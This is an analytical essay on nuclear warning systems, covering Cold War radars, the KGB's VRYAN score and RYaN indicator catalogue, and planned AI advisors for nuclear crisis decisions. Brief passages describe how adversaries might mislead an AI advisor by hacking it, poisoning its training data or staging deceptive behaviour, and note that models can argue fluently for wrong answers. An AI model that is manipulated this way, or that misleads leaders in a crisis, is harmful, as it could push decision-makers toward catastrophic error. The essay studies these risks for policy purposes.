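# Automated threat assessment: what past warning systems teach about AI advisors in crises

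## What does a threat assessment system do, and where does AI now fit in?

A threat assessment system is the people, sensors, files and computers a government uses to judge whether an adversary is preparing an attack or has already launched one. The United States and Canada built an early one in the 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its first part as a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle that watched for Soviet bombers. One of the first computer networks, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, linked the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and the Arctic radars could not detect it. The US Air Force finished a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added satellites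 in the 1970s. The Soviet Union had its own warning systems, and from 1981 it led RYaN, an intelligence programme that collected signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the West.

Governments want two kinds of warning. Strategic warning comes days to months ahead and concerns an adversary who is preparing or deciding to attack. The evidence is circumstantial, such as cancelled leave, ships putting to sea, or an unusual silence on military radio. Tactical warning comes minutes ahead and means that an attack is already on its way. The evidence is physical, such as the heat of a rocket motor or a radar echo. Usage varies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count the detection of a missile launch as strategic warning, although the Pentagon calls that work tactical warning and attack assessment.

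### The steps of a warning

Suppose a missile leaves its silo. Collection is already under way, because American satellites watch the earth continuously in infrared, though almost everything they record is of no interest. The burning motor produces a sensor reading, which is an indicator, meaning an observable event or quantity that someone takes as a sign of attack. According to Cortino and Murphy, this detection happens within minutes of liftoff. The next step is fusion, the joining of one source of data to others. As the missile coasts through the middle of its flight, radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom pick it up, and computers and operators compare the radar track with the satellite report.

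Assessment follows detection and is harder. A launch may be a test, a satellite going into orbit or the start of a war, and the heat of the motor looks much the same in each case. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present American systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking launches and human operators interpreting what they see. She adds that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context, which an AI system may lack. The operators then send their conclusion to command posts, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the operations centre in Omaha, Nebraska, of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The last step is a decision, and in the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

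Strategic warning follows the same steps more slowly. An analyst counts bombers on a satellite photograph and finds more than last month. A colleague compares the count with intercepted messages and embassy reports, an agency writes an estimate, and a minister reads two paragraphs of it. The agency has to judge what the other side intends, which a second sensor cannot settle.

At every step, people or programs discard information. The leader finally reads a few sentences that summarize an enormous quantity of data, and has neither the time nor the training to check them against that data. The steps also overlap. The Pentagon divides the work of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into five functions, from monitoring the situation to directing the forces, and Cortino and Murphy expect these to blur together in a crisis as officials reconcile conflicting reports under time pressure.

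### False alarms, missed attacks and the threshold

Such a system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that nobody is carrying out or preparing. A missed attack is a real attack, or preparation for one, that the system fails to report. Which happens more often depends heavily on the threshold, the value or number of signs at which the system raises a warning or leaders are expected to act.

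Suppose an agency watches for twenty signs of war preparation and counts each week how many are present. In quiet weeks the count runs from two to nine, since armies hold exercises and ministries sometimes work late. In the weeks before an attack it runs from seven to sixteen. If the agency warns at ten signs, it raises no false alarms, but it misses an attacker who prepares discreetly and shows only eight. If it lowers the threshold to seven, it catches every attack but also raises a false alarm in every quiet week with seven or more signs. Because the two ranges overlap, no threshold prevents both errors, and moving it reduces one only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the agency needs better signs or an independent source that narrows the overlap.

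The real problem is worse than the example because nobody knows the upper range. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so any picture of the weeks or minutes before one is partly guesswork.

States have reason to set low thresholds and decide quickly when their nuclear weapons are vulnerable on the ground. A missile silo has a fixed location and a bomber on a runway is an easy target, so an enemy who strikes first may destroy both. A leader who receives a warning must choose between launching these weapons and waiting at the risk of losing them. An incoming missile's whole flight may take less than thirty minutes, and detection, assessment and sending the order to the crews take up part of that time. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) estimates that the president would have tens of minutes at best to decide, and perhaps substantially less.

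Submarines at sea ease the pressure because an enemy cannot easily find them, and missiles on trucks do the same to a lesser degree. Geist and Lohn (2018) noted in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that Russia was nonetheless reinvesting in large silo-based missiles that on their own would probably not survive an attack. They considered this close to a policy of launching under attack, and thought that in a crisis it could press Russian leaders into a pre-emptive strike, one made because the other side seems about to attack.

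### The AI strategic advisor

A decision support system is software that gathers information, assesses it or recommends actions for a human who makes the decision. By that definition, warning computers have been decision support systems since the 1950s. An AI strategic advisor is a more ambitious system that assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends courses of action to senior leaders. The idea dates back to at least 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon, quoted by Geist and Lohn, expected chess programs to lead to machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

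Geist and Lohn's study gave the idea of an AI adviser its modern form. For the study, RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security, and asked how AI might strengthen or weaken nuclear stability by 2040. One of the two cases the study worked out in detail was "AI as a Trusted Adviser". Such an adviser needs no connection to any launcher. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI system could play parts of war games better than any human. Commanders who had seen this would probably trust its suggestions as much as those of human advisers, or more, and carry that trust into a real crisis, where it might not be justified.

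Some participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing used to it. The split seemed to follow age. Some thought it could be helpful, because an adviser of proven quality could reduce human error. But many worried that an enemy could learn to mislead the machine by hacking it, corrupting the data it learned from, or moving forces and issuing statements in a pattern chosen to produce the wrong conclusion. Participants across the workshops agreed that the riskiest period would come immediately after such a capability first appeared, before its users understood its limits.

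"Adviser" covers at least three different jobs, and the evidence for one says little about another.

- Sorting data means picking out what matters from what the sensors and agencies collect. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that, by Agahi's account, uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Engineers can test a program like this against thousands of known objects.
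- Judging intentions means saying what an adversary is up to, for instance whether a build-up on a border is an exercise or the start of an invasion. There are few past cases to test against, and even afterwards historians may dispute the right answer.
- Recommending action means proposing what to do. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, gave an example in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*: in the confusion of a nuclear war, an AI system could tell the president which targets no longer matter to the political objective and which are already destroyed.

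These tasks overlap. When a program sorts reports by how threatening they look, the sorting already involves a judgment about intentions, and a staff that shows a president only three options has given advice by leaving out the rest.

### What is in use or planned at the end of 2026

The clearest official document is a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, which the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, issued on 9 January 2026. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to individual strikes. Another, Project Grant, is intended to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The Secretary of War did not explain what that means, but interpreting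 the results of pressure seems to require judging an adversary's intentions.

The strategy also gives general-purpose models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel. The models include Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The secretary wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The public text does not mention nuclear forces, but it refers to a classified annex that may cover them.

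Officers in charge of US nuclear forces have spoken directly about using AI. At a 2025 symposium covered by TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI has to be part of the next generation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mainly because it processes data quickly. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised on the same panel that the president would always decide whether to use the weapons. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had said that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for leaders in urgent situations. The examples he gave a month later were more modest: intelligence products, the status of his forces, and a set of options that would reach the president in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. Most of this is sorting information, but drawing up options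 for a president in minutes goes further, even if a human approves the list.

A recent request to industry goes further than the speeches. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to respond to its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request. DIU wants software that fuses video, radar, satellite images and classified reports into alerts about space and missile threats, with a confidence score on each alert and a delay of no more than five seconds. The software should also attribute events to particular adversaries and find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts can't detect. These tasks go well beyond sorting information and into judging intentions. The alerts may go to an analyst, to a human supervisor or straight into automated workflows. DIU is asking for a prototype, and the request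 is not evidence that anybody has built one.

Other tools already work at the level below. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) notes that NATO's headquarters have used its Maven Smart System in exercises to follow events and speed up decisions, and that NATO declared the system fully operational in August 2026. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers a product clearly meant to make recommendations.

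A good deal of writing on this subject goes beyond these statements to inference without saying so. Saltini and colleagues separate the two more carefully than most. They report as fact that Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress calls AI "central" to the modernisation of NC3, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with the US nuclear weapons establishment on testing their models. From this they conclude that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is "highly likely" to be under way already, with launch detection and decision support as its main uses. That is plausible, but a laboratory can test a model on nuclear questions without the model being used in a warning centre, and no official quoted here has described using a language model to tell a president whether an attack is coming.

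Far less is known about Russia and China. Vaddi, who worked on these questions in government, calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military "a well-kept secret". Geist and Lohn cite Russian media reports that Perimetr, a late Soviet system that would pass launch authority to field commanders if the leadership were cut off, still exists and uses some kind of AI. Media reports are weak evidence, and "some kind of AI" could mean almost anything. Saltini and colleagues observe that China's NC3 is simpler than the American or Russian one and has less old equipment, which would let China adopt new technology faster, but this doesn't show that it has done so. China's one relevant public commitment is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover assessment or advice.

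### Old systems as evidence about new ones

The record of older warning systems is useful because little is known about the new ones and the job has hardly changed. Someone must still infer a rare, hidden event from ambiguous signs and pass that inference in time to leaders who cannot check it. Geist and Lohn point out that the scarcity of data on real nuclear attacks limits human judgement as well as machine learning. Past errors caused by these conditions will probably recur with any software, but those caused by a faulty sensor or a badly written rule are weaker evidence about AI. Engineers can often trace a radar's false report to a component, or a bad score to one term in a formula, but a language model learns its patterns from vast amounts of text and has no single rule for an auditor to correct. Unlike a radar, it can also process a diplomatic cable, which may help it recognise an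 innocent explanation. But it can argue fluently for a wrong answer, and may give a different answer when the question is reworded. Warning crews worked with the same equipment for years and came to know its faults, whereas staff who receive a new model within 30 days of each release will have much less time to do so.

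## How did the KGB's computer model measure the danger of attack?

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, reportedly began running VRYAN, a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength and gave the result as a single number. The name came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from a few pages of *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The board also used the name VRYAN for RYaN, an intelligence collection programme whose officers reported on what Western governments were doing.

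### What went into the model

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political strength. Later in the decade, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer because Western technology was advancing and relations between the superpowers had grown more complicated. The Politburo approved the idea.

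According to the board, a program continually re-evaluated a database of 40,000 elements, each with a numerical weight that set how much it counted towards the total. Military and economic specialists designed the model, and a KGB unit of about 200 employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received monthly reports.

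The board never saw the list of elements, but according to its information they reflected the factors Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. That war lasted for years, so reserves of labour and raw materials had time to affect the outcome. A nuclear exchange could be over within hours, and the success of a first strike would depend mainly on how many of the victim's weapons survived it. The model may have included weapon survival among its 40,000 elements, but outsiders don't know how much weight it had.

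### The scale

The program expressed the Soviet Union's combined military, economic and political power as a percentage of that of the United States.

| Score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The United States, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | The Soviet Union is safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union is dangerously inferior |

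If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Some KGB officers at first expected technological progress to raise the score. The board does not explain how the experts arrived at 60 or 40. The Soviet Union's score of 45 was already well short of safety by the model's standard, but no attack came.

The score is Soviet strength divided by American strength, times 100. If Soviet strength stays at 45 while American strength grows by 12.5 per cent, from 100 to 112.5, the score falls from 45 to 40, the critical threshold. At 3 per cent growth a year, this would take about four years. An American economic boom would be enough to cause it, even if nobody in Washington ordered a new weapon or changed their mind about the Soviet Union, and the Politburo would read the boom as a growing danger of attack.

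The Soviet Union could even grow every year and still approach the threshold. If its strength rose by 2 per cent a year and America's by 4 per cent, the score would be about 40 after six years and below it after seven, which could produce a false alarm. The model could also miss a planned attack. If a recession cut American strength by a tenth, the score would rise from 45 to 50, even if the president had meanwhile decided to strike.

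The score also depended heavily on the weight given to each factor. In a hypothetical model with only two factors, the Soviet Union might score 80 per cent of the American level on military power and 30 per cent on the economy. If military power counts for 30 per cent of the total, the overall score is 45. If it counts for 20 per cent, the score is 40, and if it counts for 60 per cent, the score is 60. The same facts can put the country at the critical threshold or make it safe, depending on the weights the specialists chose before entering any data. Bad data would also distort the score. If analysts overestimated American strength by an eighth, a true score of 45 would become 40.

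### The premise behind the number

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. The program calculated the two sides' strength, but not whether superiority would lead to an attack. New data could not test the analysts' assumption, because the model made no prediction that events could contradict. A month without an attack was equally compatible with scores of 45 and 65. According to the board, a 1988 US intelligence estimate described the model as a warning that conditions were "potentially conducive to a US attack", a much weaker claim than that an attack was coming.

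To test the premise, the analysts would have needed to know how often the stronger power attacked in past cases where one was far stronger than the other. The obvious cases did not support the premise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union. Japan, whose economy was far smaller, attacked the United States in 1941, during the war from which the model's designers took their factors. A KGB analyst could reasonably have answered that the early American arsenal was too small to win a war, but that leaves the premise without evidence for or against it.

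The measure was also open to a military objection, because nuclear deterrence depends less on the ratio between two countries' total strength than on whether the weaker one could still retaliate after an attack. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff and one of the officials most alarmed about American policy, wrote in September 1983 that the defender would always keep enough weapons to do unacceptable damage. If he was right, a fall from 45 to 40 would not have made an American attack any more sensible.

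The board was more pessimistic. It cited US computer simulations, which it described as approximating VRYAN, and concluded that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required, which is still some 1,500. The simulations modelled a nuclear exchange rather than calculating an index of national power, so they don't confirm the score of 45.

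How far Soviet leaders shared the premise is uncertain. By the board's account, KGB officers at headquarters generally accepted it, although many senior specialists had reservations about other views held by Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the country until his death in February 1984. Andropov told a KGB conference in May 1981 that an American first strike was possible. But two months later he told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", according to East German files quoted in Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t*. He said it wanted superiority so that it could force the Soviet Union to give way without fighting. American strength would rise and the model's score would fall whether the United States aimed to attack or only to coerce, so the score could not be used to tell which aim it had.

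### Why a single number appealed

Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that these leaders found the computer model highly credible because it was presented as scientific and put a number on a confusing balance. This is plausible, but the board offered no testimony from a Soviet leader to support it.

Soviet military modelling practice provides better evidence. In *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, a study for RAND, Levy (1992) examined the technical literature that Soviet officers wrote on modelling. The officers used the term "criteria" for what Western analysts called measures of effectiveness. Each criterion came with a norm, a value that separated acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and Soviet specialists compiled books of these norms. VRYAN's 40 and 60 fit this practice well.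 Such calculations also influenced policy. Sergei Akhromeyev, who succeeded Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff, recalled that forecasts of the military balance had contributed to the 1988 decision to cut the armed forces by 500,000 men.

The same literature contained a warning against relying on one figure. Levy quotes a 1970 Soviet book on missile design that called it "obviously impossible to establish a single and universal effectiveness criterion". For the nuclear balance alone, she found four Soviet measures. The simplest counted weapons, and the most elaborate calculated the damage they would do. VRYAN covered far more, including the economy and politics, and reduced it all to one score.

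A Politburo member could also follow a score easily over time by comparing this month's 45 with last month's figure. Any argument among the specialists over the weights ended before the report reached him, and the board mentions no margin of error. In a written estimate, analysts can at least admit that nobody knows what the other side intends. The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants on its new threat alerts raise a similar problem, because engineers have no data from a nuclear exchange to check them against.

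### How good is the evidence?

Washington learned of the model only in the spring of 1987, three years after the reported score of 45. CIA analysts then judged its existence "likely". The 1988 estimate described the information as incomplete but reliable and consistent. The board reviewed these documents, along with reports whose origins censors have since removed, and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The CIA assessment, the estimate and the board's report may all go back to the same few Soviet sources, or even to one, so they can't be counted as three independent confirmations.

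The board's account includes a claim that the Soviet Union "would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks" of the score falling below 40. Censors blacked out the beginning of that sentence, so a reader cannot tell who made the claim or whether the board believed it. According to the next paragraph, however, the model apparently had no link to military operational plans, and the board found no evidence that the Politburo had drawn up contingency plans based on its results. The board wrote that it was "not clear" how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

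The report is inconsistent even about the model's purpose. The summary says the program was meant to warn when Soviet weakness might justify a Soviet pre-emptive attack, while the main text says it was meant to warn when that weakness might tempt the Americans to strike first. A government could use a single score for both purposes, but using it to decide when to attack is much more dangerous than using it to judge the risk of being attacked.

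Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, provides some outside support. According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, he reported a large computer model that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors. But he placed it in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. Either one account names the wrong owner or the Soviet Union had two such models. His report makes it more likely that Soviet officials did this kind of work, but it doesn't confirm the scale or any score.

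East German intelligence officers doubted Soviet computing in general. In August 1984 their foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, wrote that past Soviet experience showed a danger of "computer application concepts not getting implemented". He was discussing plans to use computers in the RYaN programme, and may never have heard of the VRYAN model. Schaefer and colleagues also found references in the East German files to software problems that the two services apparently never solved. They found no sign that the services gave numerical weights to RYaN's indicators. If the KGB had these difficulties in the mid-1980s, it may have struggled to run a model with 40,000 elements in 1979. But adding up economic and military statistics is easier than scoring reports from agents, so the KGB could have run the model even if it failed to score the reports.

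Miles, who worked from the archives of former Soviet allies, concluded in 2020 that RYaN was still a "fledgling research and development project" in late 1983. He says the board called RYaN a "major factor" in Soviet fears, but the board used that phrase for the computer model. His finding therefore weakens claims about the collection programme and leaves the evidence for the model largely unchanged.

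Other writers have given the computer a larger role than the board's pages on VRYAN support. War on the Rocks (2021), for example, quotes the analyst Steve Blank, who blamed computer models for bringing the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents and takes the war scare of 1983 more seriously than Miles does, points to a secret speech in March 1981 in which Andropov told KGB officers that international tension was more acute than at any time since the Second World War. The model's scores may have helped to convince him of this, or its designers may have built in a fear that Soviet leaders already had. The 1988 estimate called it only "possible" that the results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

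## How were the signs of an attack chosen?

The KGB gave a research institute within its foreign intelligence directorate the job of choosing the signs that RYaN's officers would look for. In October 1983 the directorate's head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, said that the institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators, according to the East German files that Schaefer and colleagues published. By August 1984 the KGB had finished a catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), and sent it to the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. Historians work from a German translation in the Stasi's files.

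### Five areas and three levels

The catalogue covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Each area begins with a few main tasks, which state what the KGB wanted to find out. Under the tasks, the catalogue lists main measures, the steps a Western government would take before attacking. Under the measures, it lists special indicators, the details an observer might notice.

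A numbering system links the levels. In the political area, task 1 is to uncover a decision to attack. Measure 1.1 is an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the US president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. Special indicator 1.1.6 is a large number of official cars in the White House car park. An analyst works upwards, inferring a meeting from the cars and a decision to attack from the meeting. Either inference may be wrong; for example, the cars may belong to people who have come to discuss the budget.

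The catalogue has about 250 numbered entries, of which about 200 are special indicators. More than half of these concern politics or the military, and only fourteen concern the economy. Some entries show inside knowledge, such as the code word "Whisky" for messages from NATO commanders asking permission to use nuclear weapons. Others are careless, such as one that puts a West German command bunker in the Netherlands.

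### Strong and weak signs

A sign is useful if it is much more likely to appear before an attack than in an ordinary month. Suppose nuclear weapons leave storage in large numbers in one of every 200 ordinary months, but in half of the months before an attack. That sign is 100 times as likely before an attack. If the White House car park is unusually full in four of every ten ordinary months and in six of every ten months before an attack, that sign is only 1.5 times as likely before an attack.

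The table grades twelve of the KGB's entries by how often governments take the same step for other reasons. The KGB did not grade them this way. The grades are rough judgements, because nobody has data on the months before a nuclear attack.

| Sign in the catalogue | Other possible causes | Before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons leave storage and go to combat units | An alert during a crisis | Far likelier |
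| NATO commanders ask to use nuclear weapons | An exercise message that looks real | Far likelier |
| The president and vice-president suddenly leave for a nuclear shelter | A drill, or a threat to their lives | Far likelier |
| Missile submarines leave port in a rush | A crisis, or a test of readiness | Clearly likelier |
| Western embassies in the Soviet Union destroy documents en masse | A break in relations | Clearly likelier |
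| Transport aircraft bring masses of US troops to Europe | A yearly exercise | Somewhat likelier |
| Commanders cancel leave | An exercise, or a crisis elsewhere | Somewhat likelier |
| Farmers slaughter livestock en masse and store the meat | Drought, disease or low prices | Hardly likelier |
| Hospitals and media run a mass blood drive | A shortage or a natural disaster | Hardly likelier |
| Officials suddenly leave a dinner together | Any urgent news | Hardly likelier |
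| The largest museums close | Repairs | Hardly likelier |
| Official cars fill the White House car park | Budget talks or a state visit | Hardly likelier |

The strong signs are mostly expensive and disruptive, so governments seldom produce them by accident. The weak ones cost little, and many are political. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, explained in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that political indicators are easy to list, but an attacker needs to take very few political steps, and the visible ones are often ambiguous. She still considered the political context decisive for judging what an adversary wants. An analyst needs to know about a diplomatic quarrel to interpret a troop movement, even though the quarrel alone is poor evidence of an attack.

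A real attacker might also avoid some of the strong signs. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, said in East Berlin in August 1984 that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every measure on the list. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that he wanted the list to include only signs that were indispensable to a surprise attack, and that he warned against being deceived by the sheer number of Western measures. This was good advice, but much of his own service's catalogue consists of things a missile launch does not require, such as blood drives and museum closures.

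### Why the KGB settled for these signs

The best evidence of a coming attack would have been a document recording the decision, or a report from someone present when it was made. Shapkin said the services should use the list where they could not get such documents. In April 1986 the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) still described placing agents in the enemy's decision-making centres as the main method, with outward signs as a supplement. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who wrote a commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, concluded that neither service had an agent with access to the decision. Both had good agents at NATO headquarters, which probably explains why the catalogue is so exact about NATO's alert procedures.

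The KGB therefore watched for the consequences of a decision to attack. It assumed, in instructions sent to its stations in February 1983, that even a secret decision would require consultations and preparations that outsiders could detect (Fischer, 1997, *A Cold War Conundrum*). This assumption is partly sound, because allies consult one another and forces need orders. But an officer watching from the street can see that a meeting is taking place without learning what it is about.

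The choice of which preparations to watch for also partly reflected mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will behave as one's own side would. Fischer's commentary gives the stockpiling of oil and the slaughter of cattle as examples of what the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have done before a war. East German officers had to watch for prominent Westerners moving into protected shelters while their own government was building bunkers for its elite and rehearsing evacuations. The catalogue also lists press censorship and the cancellation of amateur radio licences. A Soviet government could have ordered either without much comment, but an American president who did so would have alarmed the country and lost any chance of surprise.

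Mirror-imaging can lead an intelligence service to raise a false alarm, but Grabo warned that it can also lead one to miss an attack. American analysts who considered an attack irrational tended to assume that the other side would think so too, and so underestimated its willingness to take risks.

Memories of June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union by surprise, may also have shaped the list. An invasion by millions of soldiers takes months of stockpiling and troop movements, which a neighbour can watch. Fischer suggests that the KGB's institute, which had little experience of warning work, applied the lessons of 1941 to the missile age. He offers this as one possible explanation and cites no document that confirms it. Miles notes that the most senior Soviet commanders of the 1980s had lived through the invasion, but he classes the disaster of 1941 as a failure to react, which a longer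 list of signs would not fix, rather than a failure of intelligence.

The civil defence entries have a better rationale than this history suggests. The KGB wanted to know about medical care "under conditions of a nuclear counterattack", and an attacker who expected retaliation would want hospital beds, shelters and blood. But these preparations would warn the victim, because a government would struggle to prepare its population in secret.

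Haste also played a small part in how the signs were chosen, because the services set some short deadlines. After Shapkin's visit, the East Germans gave themselves until 1 November 1984 to choose more officers abroad for RYaN, and until 15 December to write each of them an assignment based on the list. They were assigning tasks before anyone had worked out which signs mattered most. But Fischer found that the experts met at a leisurely pace and that East German foreign intelligence took several years to compile its own list.

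### Signs that any crisis produces

Many entries in the catalogue describe what armed forces and governments do whenever they are worried or training, such as leave bans, extra guards, protective clothing, fuller fuel tanks and staff working at night. During NATO's autumn exercises in 1983, 16,000 American troops flew to Europe under radio silence, according to Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, another contributor to Schaefer and colleagues. The catalogue included both large airlifts and changes in military communications. It also included large exercises, since an attacker could use one as cover. This worry was reasonable, because Soviet forces had done so before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

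The entries also overlap. Tighter security appears in the political area as guards for the White House and the State Department, in the military area as patrols at American and other NATO bases, and in the intelligence area as protection for officials and government buildings. A single credible bomb threat against the US government could trigger half a dozen entries in different parts of the catalogue. If officers in different cities reported them separately, the reports would look to headquarters like agreement between independent observers. Grabo called a related problem false confirmation, in which several apparently independent reports have the same origin.

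Other entries leave hardly any room for reassurance. The KGB noted that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", so an innocent explanation would not settle the matter. In 1986 the Stasi proposed additions to the list that went further. It would count either an increase or a decrease in travel between West Germany and West Berlin as a sign of tension. Either more or less activity by Western intelligence officers abroad would also be a sign. Even an effort to keep to the usual routine would count, if other changes had led the Stasi to expect more activity.

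A change in either direction can be informative if an analyst knows what is normal. The Stasi called it a "proven axiom" that unusual events make sense only against a continuously monitored normal situation. But Fischer notes that East German foreign intelligence took more than a year after the minister's order of February 1985 to organise a centre for this monitoring. And once increases, decreases and an unchanged routine can all count as signs of an attack, no observation can lower the alarm.

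### Counting signs without weights

By April 1986 the Stasi's list had 292 indicators, and the Stasi reported that 226 of them, or 77 per cent, were covered "though to varying degree". Schaefer and colleagues say the KGB's 1984 catalogue had 292 indicators, but that catalogue has only about 250 numbered entries, so the number probably belongs to the East German version or a later edition. Miles dates the final list to 1986 and says that in autumn 1983 the services had still not settled which signs to include or how to balance them.

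Fischer finds the term "covered" unclear, but it presumably meant that somebody was in a position to watch for the sign. The Stasi wanted more effort on the political and military leadership in particular, and admitted that it had no reliable way to monitor the enemy's strategic nuclear forces. Most of the strong signs in the table above concern these subjects, so the 77 per cent figure makes the coverage look better than it was.

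Fischer found no evidence in the files that either service had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights. If analysts simply count indicators, a full car park adds as much to the total as a warhead leaving its bunker. The files also show no threshold number of indicators at which the services would have predicted an attack. This is odd, because the KGB reportedly gave its VRYAN model both weights and a critical threshold. The Stasi wrote that it had so far collected as many indicators as possible, and planned to identify "key indicators" during 1986. It did mark those it considered least ambiguous, so its analysts knew that some were better than others.

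Nobody knows whether RYaN's analysts simply counted signs. If they did, and each of the 226 covered signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any month for an innocent reason, an average month would produce 226 × 0.05, or about 11, false signs. If the appearance of one sign also did not change the chance of another, the chance of a month with none would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 226 times, or roughly 1 in 100,000. Headquarters would almost never see an empty report, however peaceful the world was.

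A threshold could deal with this background. In about 97 months out of 100 the count would lie between 5 and 18, so a service that warned only at 20 or more signs would raise a false alarm in about one month in a hundred. But if NATO held a large exercise that raised the chance of each of forty signs from 5 to 60 per cent, the count that month would average about 33, and a false alarm would be almost certain. A discreet attacker who used only forces already on alert might add eight signs to the usual background. The total would be about 19, which is just below the threshold and far below the count for the exercise.

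The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends on it. At 1 per cent, an average month would produce two or three signs, and about one month in ten would produce none. The independence assumption is false, because one exercise or bomb threat sets off many signs together. The average would still be 11, but signs with a common cause arrive in clusters, so there would be more quiet months than the calculation predicts and more months with thirty or forty signs. An analyst who treated each sign as separate evidence would find such a busy month alarming, even if a single harmless event had caused most of the signs.

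### The case for the catalogue, and the American lists

Jones thinks the full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational and effective than earlier accounts did. Those accounts relied on a shorter list published by Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain. Jones notes that RYaN's watchers discovered the secret American plans to keep a government running during a nuclear war, including two presidential aircraft with equipment designed to work under nuclear attack. A long list also makes deception harder, because an enemy can hide one preparation more easily than two hundred.

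Jones also points out that American intelligence did similar things. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency worked on a list of indicators for CIA station chiefs to monitor. US Army training materials suggest that an observer could have predicted the attack on Iraq in January 1991 from the number of pizzas going to the Pentagon. But this example makes weak signs look more useful than they are, because people already expected a war that month and the deliveries could help only with predicting its timing. In a quiet year, the same number of deliveries would show only that people were working late.

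His defence is convincing for many of the individual entries but less so for the catalogue as a whole, because well-informed observers could still reach a wrong conclusion if nobody had told them how to combine what they saw.

Kryuchkov claimed in October 1983 that even the United States had not finished building an equivalent of RYaN. According to Grabo, American analysts had been compiling indicator lists since the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. An indicator was an activity that might precede a war, and an indication was evidence that the activity was happening. After North Korea's surprise attack on the South in June 1950, the US government set up the Watch Committee, a group from several agencies that met at least once a week for 25 years to judge what the indications meant.

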